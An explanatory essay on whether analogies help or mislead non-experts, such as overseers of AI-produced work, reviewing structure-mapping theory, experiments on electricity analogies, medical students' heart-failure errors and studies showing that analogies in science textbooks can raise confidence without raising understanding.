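# How explanation by analogy helps or misleads non-experts judging unfamiliar technology

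## What an analogy does and how to tell whether it helped

Explanation by analogy compares something unfamiliar with something the listener already knows, so that the listener can apply conclusions about the familiar thing to the unfamiliar one. Teachers often use it, as do expert witnesses, lawyers and government advisers, whose listeners often have to act on what they hear. Such a listener is an overseer, a person (such as a juror, judge, official or user of an AI system's advice) who must approve, reject or limit something that other people understand better. An overseer can understand a comparison and still decide badly if the two things differ in a way that matters to the decision.

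AI systems now produce work that no overseer can check by reading it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and Alpöge published no accompanying paper. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. Reading the code at one line a second, without sleep, would take a person more than six months, and they would understand very little of it.

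Nobody has to read the proof to know that it is right. The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but left the explanation of its new ideas to later work. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and put this one last. By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

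So a specialist with 265 pages of help still lacks most of the argument. An official who has to respond to this proof, for example by deciding whether to restrict the models that can do such work, will get a few sentences, and many of them will probably be comparisons. Keith Taber (2025), in *What's the point of explaining science in the public domain?*, explains that people can hold only a little new information in working memory at a time, and can make sense of it only by using ideas they already have. Comparisons for this proof appeared quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge comparing one obstacle to "differentiating whole numbers", which helps only mathematicians. He also quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky comparing the news to a private company's announcement of a million tons of partly enriched uranium.

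### How a listener interprets an analogy

The familiar thing in an analogy is the source, and the unfamiliar thing is the target. A mapping matches the parts and relations of the source to those of the target. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner, who calls the source the "base", worked out the rules people seem to follow when they build a mapping.

She starts from the idea that people are very selective about which similarities matter in an analogy. Someone who hears that a battery is like a reservoir takes it to mean that both store energy and release it to power something else, rather than counting everything they have in common. The comparison would not improve if batteries and reservoirs both tended to be cylindrical, and their differences in size, colour and substance do not weaken it. Similarly, nobody thinks "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is a better analogy than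 "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" because 3 is more like 2 than like 200.

Gentner distinguishes attributes from relations. An attribute describes one object, such as the sun being yellow, while a relation connects two or more, such as the planet revolving around the sun. Higher-order relations connect whole statements, as when the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve.

Her main example is the comparison of the atom with the solar system. The listener matches the objects, sun to nucleus and planet to electron, and discards their attributes, so that nobody comes away thinking the nucleus is yellow. The relations remain as candidates. The sun attracts the planet, the planet revolves around the sun, the sun is more massive than the planet, and the sun is hotter than the planet. (Gentner allows that the order can vary, since a listener may use the relations to work out which object goes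 with which.)

"More massive than" and "hotter than" have exactly the same form, yet people carry over the one and leave the other behind. Gentner's explanation is what she calls the systematicity principle: people prefer a relation that belongs to a connected system of relations over one that stands alone. In the solar system, distance, attraction, revolution and relative mass all depend on one another. Weaken the attraction and the planet moves farther out; make the planet heavier than the sun and the sun will go round the planet. Heat plays no part in any of this. For the sun and a planet the connections are

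$$F = \frac{G\,m_s m_p}{R^2} = m_s a_s = m_p a_p$$

where *F* is the size of the force, *G* the gravitational constant, *R* the distance, and *m* and *a* the mass and acceleration of each body. For the nucleus and an electron they are

$$F = \frac{k\,q_n q_e}{R^2} = m_n a_n = m_e a_e$$

where *q* is the size of each electric charge and *k* is another constant. A listener need not know these equations. Gentner assumes that a vague sense of force, mass and motion belonging together is often enough.

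Analogies are worth having because they let listeners infer things the speaker never said. A listener told only that the atom is like the solar system can, after matching the objects and with a connected system in hand, draw further conclusions about the atom. They might correctly infer that the electron would sit farther out if the pull on it were weaker. They might also wrongly infer that a heavier nucleus must pull harder on its electron, because a heavier sun would pull harder on its planets. Mass sets the strength of the pull in the solar system, but charge sets it in the atom. The nucleus of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, is about twice as massive as that of ordinary hydrogen but has the same charge, so at a given distance it pulls on its electron no harder.

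Both inferences come out of the same connected system, the very one that the systematicity principle favours. A listener who knows no physics has nothing with which to tell them apart. (The orbit itself is arguably a worse case. In quantum mechanics an electron has no definite path around the nucleus, so even "revolves around", which Gentner lists among the relations people carry over, is wrong if they take it literally.)

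A better theory would not remove this problem. Gentner deliberately made her rules depend only on how a person's knowledge is structured, not on what it is about. If listeners carried over only what they already found plausible, an analogy could never teach them anything new. She writes in a footnote that the plausibility of the resulting inferences affects whether people finally accept the analogy, "but this is a separate matter". A student can rely on a teacher or an experiment to check those inferences, but an overseer has often turned to the analogy precisely because he cannot check them himself. Gentner's earlier paper, *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science* (1980), gives historical examples of both a helpful and a misleading analogy. Water waves helped people to reason about light, while putrefaction misled them about chemical processes.

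Gentner summarises one set of studies that supports her structure-mapping account of how people interpret analogies. People wrote down what they took comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" to mean, and judges who did not know the theory sorted each statement into attributes and relations. Relations were more common. People also rated as most apt the analogies for which they had written down the most relational information. This is a little worrying for overseers, because the ratings tracked how much people could draw from a comparison, and the studies did not test how much of it was true. Gentner and Clement compared structure-mapping with three rival accounts, including Keith Holyoak's pragmatic account, which gives the listener's goals a larger role in deciding what to map. If Holyoak is right, an overseer with a definite decision in mind may at least look for the relation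 that decision depends on, but he still has to know whether that relation holds in the target.

### Hidden differences

A hidden difference is a difference between source and target that the analogy leaves out and that would change the judgment. Every analogy leaves out many differences, but nearly all of them are harmless because they wouldn't change the judgment.

Another of Gentner's examples shows that whether an analogy helps depends on the decision. "Heat is like water" can explain why a warm house cools in winter. The house is compared to a vessel, and heat to the water inside it. People know that water flows out of a punctured vessel, so they conclude that heat flows out through gaps in the house. A homeowner who seals a draughty window for this reason has decided well. Now suppose the same homeowner has money for window seals or wall insulation, but not both. Water does not leave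 a vessel through a sound wall, but heat leaves a house through a sound wall all winter. A homeowner relying on the analogy can miss this difference, which matters for the second decision but not the first.

### Four outcomes that studies measure

Researchers who ask whether an analogy "worked" may be measuring any of four things.

Felt understanding is how well people think they understand something, usually measured by asking them to rate it. Comprehension is how well they answer questions that test their understanding. Taber calls these subjective and objective understanding, and expects them to be related, but far from perfectly. He says every teacher has met students who score high marks on a topic but insist that it makes no sense to them, and others who seem satisfied but have understood something quite different. This observation comes from teaching experience rather than measurement,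 but experiments with science textbooks have found that analogies can raise confidence without raising comprehension. Taber's own example is the sentence "the nucleus is the brain of the cell". It could start a useful discussion of how a nucleus is and is not like a brain. Without that discussion, a person who can repeat the sentence may feel that he knows what a cell nucleus does.

A change of attitude is a shift in what people favour, fear or are willing to pay for. Correct judgment means reaching the right decision by a standard independent of the analogy, such as the facts of the case or a calculation. When the decision is whether to follow an AI system's advice, correct judgment is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

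A study showing that an analogy produced one of these results doesn't show that it produced the others. After hearing that heat is like water, the homeowner may rate her understanding at nine out of ten. She may also pass a comprehension test if the questions are about holes and draughts, where water and heat behave alike. A question about solid walls would catch her error, but the test writer has to know to ask it. Her attitude may change too, making her much keener to spend money on keeping the house warm. That is sensible if the house is cold, but she then buys window seals when she needs insulation.

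People can also judge correctly while understanding almost nothing, as when a mathematician accepts the Riemann proof because of the Lean checks. Others are right by luck or because they trusted the right person, so a good decision is weak evidence that the analogy explained anything.

Attitudes are the hardest of the four to interpret. An analogy that makes people more worried about a technology is an improvement only if they worried too little before, and an attitude survey cannot show whether they did. Some decisions have no agreed standard to be judged against, such as when a court must apply an old law to a new machine. In those cases, one can only identify the factual belief on which the decision rested and check whether the analogy left people with a true one.

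### Questions to put to an analogy

Whether an analogy helps depends partly on who chose it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy* entry reports early research finding that people choosing their own analogies often fail to think of a useful earlier case, even one they remember, and tend to pick cases that look similar on the surface rather than cases that work the same way. Other researchers later disputed these findings, according to the entry. When someone else chooses the analogy, that person also chooses which relations will come easily to the listener's mind. For example, a seller of window seals has good reason to compare heat to water, which leaks through gaps.

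The first step is to identify the relation the decision depended on. This is best done before judging the quality of the analogy, because a rich, vivid comparison draws attention to whatever it happens to cover. The second step is to check whether the source of the analogy has that relation. The homeowner's choice depended on whether heat passes through solid walls. Water does not pass through the walls of a sound vessel, so even careful thought about water would not have helped her.

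The last question is what check was available, because an overseer with a good check can reach the right judgment despite a bad analogy. The homeowner could have looked at her walls through a thermal camera. The Riemann proof had a very good check. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) lists the tests he ran on the day the proof was released. One independently written checker went through the full exported proof in under half an hour and accepted it.

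But a check covers only what someone ran it on. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about a different result, OpenAI's proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof published with it. A reader who took the successful Lean check as confirmation of the written argument would have been mistaken. An analogy is even further removed from the code than a written proof is, and Lean cannot check it.

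Many overseers will have much less to go on. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. A hospital administrator who must now decide whether to pay for an early change of encryption cannot inspect the weaknesses and would not understand them if she could. Somebody will tell her that changing encryption is like changing the locks. Both companies also say they are bringing forward the change in their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is evidence she can use without understanding the mathematics.

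## Electricity explained as flowing water or as a moving crowd

Electric circuits are useful for testing analogies because current is invisible but can be calculated. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, used circuits to test whether people who describe electricity as "flowing" reason from what they know about water or merely borrow the word. If they do reason from the analogy, people who picture electricity as water should make different mistakes about the same circuit than people who picture it as a moving crowd.

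The study used the two analogies that came up most often when people talked about electricity. In the first, wires are pipes, a battery is a pump or a raised tank, and a resistor (a component that impedes current) is a narrow stretch of pipe. Voltage is the water pressure, and current is the amount of water passing a point each second. In the second, a crowd hurries along a corridor. Voltage is how hard the crowd pushes, current is how many people pass a point each second, and a resistor is a barrier with a narrow gate.

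### Four circuits

A 6-volt battery connected to one 3-ohm resistor drives a current of 2 amperes, because Ohm's law, $I = V/R$, gives the current *I* as the voltage *V* divided by the resistance *R*. A second battery or a second resistor can be added either in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side). The table gives the new current in each case, and the answer that Gentner and Gentner expected from people using each analogy.

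| Added to the circuit | New current | Expected from water | Expected from crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery in series | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 amperes | More (right) | More (right) |
| Battery in parallel | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 amperes | The same (right) | No clear answer |
| Resistor in series | 6 ÷ (3 + 3) = 1 ampere | Less (right) | Less (right) |
| Resistor in parallel | (6 ÷ 3) + (6 ÷ 3) = 4 amperes | Less (wrong) | More (right) |

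Anyone who thinks that batteries push current and resistors hinder it will get the series circuits right, with or without an analogy. The same rule gives the wrong answer for both parallel circuits, so the choice of analogy should matter there.

The water analogy helps with batteries because they combine the way water tanks do. Stacking one tank on another doubles the height of the water, which doubles the pressure and the flow at the outlet. Placing the tanks side by side leaves the height and the flow unchanged, but the supply lasts longer. The crowd analogy has no good counterpart to a battery. In the version that Gentner and Gentner later taught, the crowd consisted of mice and the battery was a loudspeaker shouting encouragement at them, and it is hard to say why two loudspeakers side by side should have less effect than two in a row.

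The crowd analogy is more useful for resistors. Two equal resistors side by side let through twice the current of one, just as two gates side by side let through twice as many people. People who picture pipes tend to think that two narrow places hinder the water more than one, so they predict less current. One participant decided that the divided pipe "just functions as one big pipe of some obscure description". When the experimenter suggested that she imagine a crowd instead, she quickly worked out the right answer.

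Water does behave like current through parallel resistors, since two narrow pipes side by side carry twice as much as one. A plumber might do perfectly well with the water analogy, but gates are easier to think about. The crowd analogy is arguably less accurate for resistors in series, because two turnstiles in a row that each admit sixty people a minute still let through about sixty, whereas a second resistor halves the current. But the question asked only for "greater", "equal" or "less", and Gentner and Gentner assumed that people would expect two gates to slow a crowd more than one.

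The mistake about parallel resistors could matter to a landlord deciding whether tenants may run two heaters from one extension lead. Each heater is a resistor, and the lead connects them in parallel. On a 230-volt supply, one 2-kilowatt heater draws nearly 9 amperes and two draw more than 17, well above the 13-ampere rating of a British plug fuse. A landlord who believes that adding resistors always reduces the current has a reason to allow the second heater.

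### People who brought their own analogy

In the first experiment, 36 high-school and college students who knew little physical science worked through a booklet of the four circuits. For each, they marked whether the current and voltage would be greater than, equal to or less than those in the simple circuit. The booklet asked only afterwards whether they had been thinking of flowing fluid, moving objects or something else. It ended with questions about how tanks of water behave.

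Gentner and Gentner's main analysis covered fifteen of the 36 participants. Seven consistently pictured electricity as a fluid and also answered two questions about water correctly, and eight consistently pictured it as moving objects. As predicted, the water group did better on batteries than on resistors, while the crowd group did better on resistors, particularly in parallel, than on batteries.

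This evidence is weak. Gentner and Gentner report the difference in pattern as statistically significant, but their *F* value of 4.53 is just below the usual 5 per cent threshold, which is about 4.67 for groups of this size. Gentner (1981), in *Generative Analogies as Mental Models*, gives different group sizes (nine and seven) for what appears to be the same experiment. The researchers also did not assign the analogies, so a student who already had the right idea about parallel resistors might have found a crowd the natural way to describe it when filling in the booklet.

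### Teaching people an analogy

The second experiment dealt with that last problem by giving different people different analogies. Eighteen students from the Boston area, who knew little or nothing about electronics, learned Ohm's law and read a one-page description of one model. An experimenter's error left the groups uneven: seven read about the mice, six about water driven by a pump, and five about water from a reservoir. To stay in the study, students had to solve at least four of five simple Ohm's law problems. They then compared the four circuits with a simple one, first in words and then by marking values on scales.

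Gentner and Gentner made two main predictions. The mice should help most with parallel resistors, and the reservoir should help most with batteries.

| Share of answers | Mice | Pump | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel resistors: current greater or equal (words) | 93% | 58% | 70% |
| Parallel resistors: current greater (scales) | 71% | 50% | 40% |
| Parallel resistors: voltage equal (words) | 86% | 42% | 50% |
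| Parallel batteries: voltage equal (words) | 64% | 33% | 40% |
| Parallel batteries: voltage equal (scales) | 86% | 33% | 20% |

The first prediction more or less held. The mice group beat the two water groups combined on both comparisons in words. But the 93 per cent includes people who answered "equal", which is wrong for the current leaving the battery. On the scales, only "greater" counted, and the mice group's lead was small enough to be chance.

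The second prediction failed. The reservoir group did no better than the others on parallel batteries, and on the scales the mice group did significantly better than both water groups. Gentner and Gentner call this surprising, and it is a problem for their theory, which predicted that the mice model would work poorly for batteries. The reservoir group also had trouble with the easy case of two resistors in series. Only 10 per cent of its answers correctly put the current lower, compared with 58 per cent in the pump group.

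### Misunderstanding the source

Gentner and Gentner had also tested what people knew about the sources themselves. On questions about the rate of flow when two reservoirs, pumps or loudspeakers work together, the reservoir group scored 35 per cent, the pump group 42 and the mice group 32. The reservoir group could hardly learn about batteries from stacked tanks if they did not know what stacked tanks do. (The mice group understood loudspeakers no better, so their success with batteries probably did not come from the analogy at all.)

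College-educated people showed the same confusion in later interviews. In a steady flow, the same amount of water passes every point each second, but many thought that water leaves the tank strong and fast, weakens along the pipe, and weakens sharply at a narrow place. They also treated pressure, speed and rate of flow as a single "strength". People similarly expected the current in a circuit to fade on its way round. These matching errors are arguably better evidence that people reason from analogies than the successes are, though someone with a vague idea of "strength" might apply it separately to water and to electricity.

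The first experiment went better than the second partly because it had excluded people who pictured electricity as water but misunderstood how water behaves. Gentner and Gentner also suggest that one page of description may not have persuaded people in the second to give up the picture they already had. Jurors and officials are more like the second group, because nobody checks that they understand water pressure before an expert tells them that voltage is like it.

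Other research also suggests that students may understand water too poorly for the analogy to help. *Electric fluid to electric current* (2019), a review, cites a study of 33 British pupils who understood water flow poorly, and other work that attributes the water model's failures to students' inability to tell pressure from rate of flow. *3D-Printable Height Models for DC Circuits* (2018) describes an approach based on gravity, which lets students use what they already know about height and potential energy. Almost none of them confused current with voltage in the test afterwards, but they also had printed models to look at, so the gravity analogy may not fully explain the result. By contrast, *Improving Student Understanding of Electric Circuits Through Real-World Analogies*, a preliminary study of 50 engineering students, found that water analogies worked best and that a running track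 had mixed success. This may be because engineering students know more about water.

### Medical students and the failing heart

An analogy can also mislead people who know the source well and know that it differs from the target. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) describes medical students who had learned about blood flow by comparison with household plumbing. In rigid pipes under constant pressure, resistance is the main thing opposing the flow, and it depends mostly on how narrow the pipe is. In the body, flow also depends on the stretchiness of the vessels and the inertia of the blood, which the heart accelerates at every beat. Students tended to ignore these factors or treat them as resistance, for example by supposing that stretchiness matters only because it changes a vessel's width.

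None of these students thought that blood vessels were rigid. They could have named the difference if asked, and most had heard a full account of all three factors, but they had missed what follows from the difference.

Their beliefs about heart failure were less accurate. A single fibre of skeletal muscle, the kind that moves the limbs, pulls harder as it stretches to a certain length, then more weakly beyond it. The whole heart also pumps harder as it fills, so the two curves look alike at first on a graph. Many students concluded that the heart's curve must also turn down, and that a heart fails when overfilling stretches its fibres too far. Spiro and colleagues say that the fibres in a living heart never stretch that far. The heart weakens because the processes that activate its muscle break down, and it enlarges in response.

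Several comparisons supported this mistake. Students likened the whole heart to one fibre. They also assumed that heart muscle, like skeletal muscle, always contracts at full activation, so they did not consider activation, the real cause. Some compared a failing heart to an overstretched balloon, which fits its size and weakness but suggests the wrong cause. Students had mostly come up with the fibre comparison on their own, though Spiro and colleagues found the same error among some doctors and in some textbooks.

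The error was still being taught in 2014, when the teaching case *Facilitating the transition from physiology to hospital wards* asked students whether a patient's heart was on the "ascending or descending limb" of its curve and how they would treat it in each case. *The use of Guyton's approach to the control of cardiac output* (2024) instead describes a curve that flattens sharply once the heart can fill no further, after which extra fluid raises the pressure but not the output. It adds that too much pressure can weaken the heart by hindering its own blood supply, which is a different mechanism from overstretched fibres. A doctor who believed either account would stop giving fluid at that point, so the wrong explanation may do little harm to that decision, but it would matter more to a doctor choosing which cause to treat.

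Spiro and colleagues make a stronger case that students made these errors than that analogies caused them. Their examples come from open-ended discussions with students, in studies that were mostly about something else, and they leave the methods and detailed results to other papers. They describe no comparison group that learned the same material without analogies, so some of these students might have oversimplified the heart anyway.

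### Using several analogies

Their remedy is to add further analogies, each chosen to correct a fault in the one before. Their example is muscle contraction. Inside a muscle fibre, tiny arms called cross-bridges reach out from one set of filaments, grip a neighbouring set and pull it towards the middle, then let go and grip it again further along.

Teachers often compare the cross-bridges to a rowing crew. This helps students picture many small arms moving back and forth, but it also suggests that the arms all pull in unison and can get tangled like oars. Because a crew also moves its boat in one direction, Spiro and colleagues first split the crew into two halves that face each other and row towards the middle.

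Oars slip through water, though, while cross-bridges grip something and pull it in. To show this, they add a turnbuckle, a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together as it turns. It also shows that the fibre can shorten only so far. They keep the rowers because the turnbuckle has no part that represents the cross-bridges. They then add a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grows thinner and tighter when pulled, to show that stretching has a limit too. Finally, they put the rowers in a galley where someone calls out who should row, because a muscle does not use every cross-bridge on every stroke. None of these analogies explains where the rowers get their energy, which a student needs to know to understand heart failure.

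To keep this manageable, students imagine the pictures overlaid and focus on whichever suits the question. For a question about stretching, they picture the finger trap clearly and the turnbuckle only faintly.

Spiro and colleagues had not finished any formal test of this method in 1988. They reported that it worked well in informal use and invited readers to notice its effect on themselves. This is evidence that people felt they understood the material, but it doesn't show whether they did.

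*Promoting fourth graders' conceptual change of their understanding of electric current* (2005) reports a controlled test of a similar idea. The researchers randomly assigned 32 children to learn about series and parallel circuits with no analogy, one analogy, several similar analogies or several complementary ones. They concluded that analogies deepened the children's understanding and helped them overcome misconceptions. Spiro's remedy depends on the comparison between several analogies and one, but with about eight children in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference between them.

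Combining analogies is also difficult in practice, because someone who understands muscle has to notice what each analogy gets wrong and find another that corrects it. A medical school can do that over a term, but an official with one briefing depends on the adviser, who may prefer to stop after the rowing crew analogy.

### Saying where an analogy breaks down

An easier safeguard is to tell people where the analogy fails. This is one step in Teaching-With-Analogies, a method that the education researcher Shawn Glynn and his colleagues based on what expert teachers and textbook authors do. The *Science Teaching Series* from California State University, Northridge, lists the six steps. The teacher introduces the new concept, reviews the familiar one, identifies the relevant features of both, maps the similarities, states the limitations and draws conclusions. Teaching notes from the University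 of Southern California apply the steps to an analogy between a cell and a Lego brick. Gray and Holyoak (2021) discuss comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen, and note that kitchens do not reproduce by splitting in two. They think such an analogy can still be valuable if the instructor recognises its shortcomings.

Of the six steps, reviewing the source could reveal that a learner thinks water weakens as it flows round the pipes, provided the teacher asks questions and does not just remind the class that they have all seen a tap. Another step, stating the limitations, deals with hidden differences, such as that water pours out of a cut pipe, whereas cutting a wire stops the current. Listing such differences would not have helped Gentner and Gentner's reservoir group, because stacked tanks and stacked batteries do behave alike.

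Studies of analogies in science lessons often don't test the warning. *Elaborate Analogies in Science Text* (2004), for instance, found that trainee teachers learned more from texts that spelled out the similarities in words and pictures, which supports the mapping step.

Zook and Di Vesta (1991), in *Instructional Analogies and Conceptual Misrepresentations*, came closer to testing the warning, with 193 third-grade children. They varied whether the children learned explicitly or only implicitly what governed the source relations that belonged in the target, the source relations that conflicted with it, and the target itself. Children who learned by analogy drew more wrong conclusions from irrelevant relations and surface features than children who were unaware of the analogy. They drew fewer wrong conclusions from the conflicting relations when the explanation was explicit about both those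 relations and the target.

Not every study finds that analogies cause such errors. *Evaluating the effects of analogy enriched text on the learning of science* reports two studies in which participants, ranging from third-graders to college students, read texts about day and night and the seasons. Those whose texts included analogies recalled more and made fewer invalid inferences. The researchers conclude that teachers can use analogies "without reservation", which seems too strong because only a few participants in either study learned the correct explanation.

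Spiro and colleagues doubt that even detailed warnings are enough, because their students kept the simple analogy and forgot the corrections. Zook and Di Vesta's result is a little more hopeful, and the two findings are compatible if a useful warning has to explain how the thing being described works. The medical students already knew that blood vessels stretch, but needed someone to explain how stretching affects the flow. Similarly, the landlord needs to hear that a second heater adds its own current to the first, since hearing only that electricity is not exactly like water would not help him much.

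## Science textbooks that raise confidence without raising understanding

The medical students who misunderstood heart failure did not know it, so they had no reason to go back to the textbook. Readers often misunderstand a text without noticing. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) asked people to search texts for contradictions. Some missed a contradiction between two neighbouring sentences and still rated their comprehension as high.

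An analogy may make this mistake more likely. ECR Hub's *Effects of instructional analogies on illusions of understanding in Introductory Geoscience*, which describes a research project on geology teaching, gives the example of comparing the Earth's crust to a layer cake. Students know what a layer cake is, and may mistake this for knowing about layers of rock. If so, they will stop studying too early.

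Readers may not understand the familiar half of an analogy very well either. People tend to think they understand how everyday things work better than they do, which is called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?* (Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley, 2025) summarises the twelve studies in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil first showed this in 2002. People rated how well they understood devices such as toilets and sewing machines, then tried to write out how each one worked. Their ratings fell after they did this, and fell further after a question about the device's mechanism. People were most overconfident about familiar devices with visible parts, which textbook authors also like to use in analogies.

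The illusion of understanding may be smaller than it looks. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found that people rated their understanding more accurately when told to think about the physical process inside a device instead of what the device does. Some of Rozenblit and Keil's participants may have rated how well they knew what a device does, when the researchers meant to ask how well they knew how it works.

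### Relative accuracy

Researchers can check a reader's confidence by asking her to predict her test score. The gap between prediction and score shows whether she is overconfident, but it also depends on how hard the test is, as *Metacognitive effects of instructional visuals* points out. The gap is also a poor measure of whether she knows which topics she has understood. For that, researchers use relative accuracy, which is the correlation between one reader's predicted and actual scores across several texts.

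In this invented example, two readers make the same predictions about five texts, each followed by a test of five questions.

| Text | Both readers predict | Reader A scores | Reader B scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Vision | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Circulation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weather | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Lightning | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Relative accuracy | | 0.79 | −0.79 |

With *p* for each prediction, *s* for each score and a bar for the reader's own average, relative accuracy is

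$$r = \frac{\sum (p-\bar p)(s-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum (p-\bar p)^2 \, \sum (s-\bar s)^2}}$$

which for Reader A is 5 ÷ √(10 × 4), or about 0.79. A value of 1 would mean that scores rose exactly in step with predictions, and 0 that the predictions were no guide at all.

Both readers overestimate their average score by one question, and if they have time to reread one text, both will choose the one on atoms. That is a sensible choice for Reader A but a waste of time for Reader B, because he did as well on atoms as on anything else and doesn't know that he misunderstood lightning.

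### Analogies in full-length texts

In *When Analogies Harm*, Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues (2018) used this measure with psychology students in Chicago, most of whom knew little about the science. In the first experiment, 83 students read five texts of about 550 words each, on the topics in the table above. A randomly chosen half of the students read versions with an added analogy, which made each text about 190 words longer. One analogy compared the atom to the solar system, another compared the eye to a camera, and a third compared the circulation of the blood to a city's plumbing. After each text, the students predicted how many of five questions they would get right. They took the tests after reading all the texts. The questions were about how the ideas in each text related to one another, not about the subjects used for comparison, such as cameras or plumbing.

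The analogies did not change the students' average prediction (about 3 out of 5), score (about 2) or relative accuracy. A difference appeared only when the researchers grouped the students by what they said they had based their predictions on. Nearly two-thirds mentioned superficial things, such as how interesting the text was or how much of it they remembered. The others had considered whether they could explain or connect the main ideas.

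The second experiment, with 98 students, used better analogies. The researchers dropped the atom text, because the solar system was the only analogy that had not seemed to help, and added texts that compared global warming to a parked car and the hormone system to satellite television. They also spread each analogy through the text. This time the analogies improved comprehension, from an average of about 2.2 correct answers to 2.6, while predictions hardly changed. Relative accuracy followed the same pattern as before.

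| Relative accuracy | Without analogies | With analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, superficial basis | 0.20 | −0.13 |
| Experiment 1, ability to explain | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Experiment 2, superficial basis | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| Experiment 2, ability to explain | 0.21 | 0.35 |

On average, readers did worst on the topics they thought they understood best, as Wiley and colleagues emphasise. But both negative values are close enough to zero that it is safer to conclude that these readers' predictions were useless. Predictions are not very accurate without analogies either, since similar studies typically find a relative accuracy of around 0.27.

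The evidence that the analogies caused the problem is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among readers who relied on superficial cues, analogies made a statistically significant difference only in the second experiment. Students were also classed as relying on such cues or not by how they described their reasoning after the tests. A third experiment addressed this by assigning the approach, telling 50 students to ask themselves whether they could explain each process to a friend and another 50 to consider how easy, interesting or familiar the text was. Relative accuracy was 0.34 in the first group and 0.06 in the second, although the difference was not significant on two alternative measures. Everyone in this experiment read texts with analogies, so it shows that the advice to the first group helped, but not whether readers of texts without analogies needed it less.

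In the second experiment, readers learned something from the analogies, and their average overconfidence shrank because scores rose more than predictions did. Yet many of them could no longer tell which topics they had understood, a problem that can be missed when an explanation is tested only by its average effect.

Writers often cite Allison Jaeger and Jennifer Wiley's *Reading an Analogy Can Cause the Illusion of Comprehension* (2015) as showing that analogies make people feel they understand more. Students found texts with analogies more interesting and easier to understand, according to Wiley and colleagues. But Griffin and colleagues, who include Wiley, report that the 2015 study found no general rise in students' judgments of their own understanding. Where analogies led to overconfidence, it was mostly because readers understood less. For example, readers of a text on the greenhouse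 effect scored lower if it also described a car parked in the sun with its windows up or down. This kind of overconfidence is arguably harder to notice than a rise in confidence, because the reader feels no different from usual.

### Geology in a sentence and in a chapter

The texts in those studies explained in detail how source and target matched, which real textbooks seldom do. Griffin and colleagues cite an analysis of seven introductory geology textbooks and online resources that found 874 analogies, 81 per cent of them with no explanation of the match. A typical one compares, in a single sentence, magma rising through denser rock to oil rising above vinegar in salad dressing.

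Bare comparisons like this raise confidence. In *Analogies in Geology Textbooks May Create Illusions of Understanding*, Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) showed 76 students 28 sentences about geology, and half the students saw the textbook's analogy in each sentence. On a five-point scale, the analogies raised the average rating of how familiar students found the concepts from 2.03 to 2.90, and of how much they expected to understand of a short text about each concept from 2.62 to 3.24. Students rarely gave a rating of 4 or 5 without an analogy.

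This study also offers some support for the idea that familiarity with the source makes the target feel more familiar. Students who knew the everyday objects better expected to understand more geology, and the correlation was 0.53 when the sentences mentioned those objects but 0.25 when they didn't. However, each group had fewer than forty students, so this difference could be due to chance. Some of the sources were hardly familiar to students. Most gave adding ballast to a submarine the lowest possible familiarity rating, so that comparison was unlikely to make the geology feel easy.

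Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley repeated the result with 61 students and 37 statements. The average rating rose from 2.96 without analogies to 3.45 with them, and no concept had a lower average rating with its analogy. Ratings rose even though the analogies made the statements longer and more complicated, which otherwise went with lower ratings.

They then put the same statements back into textbook passages of about a thousand words, and the effect on confidence disappeared. The 54 students who read these passages predicted similar scores with or without analogies. They were badly overconfident either way, expecting on average 1.19 more correct answers out of five than they got. The analogies did not improve their scores. On two of the six topics, scores were lower with analogies, but only at the edge of statistical significance, and with six comparisons, one such result could easily occur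 by chance.

An analogy raised confidence when students saw a single sentence but not when they read a chapter. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the rest of the chapter outweighs the analogy's effect, since the key statements made up only about a quarter of the sentences. A long passage may also show readers how much there is to understand. Another reason could be that the two experiments asked different questions. The students who saw single sentences were predicting how well they would understand a text they had not read. Someone who has just seen a helpful comparison might reasonably expect the text to contain more of them, which is not quite the same as overestimating how well they understood what they had already read.

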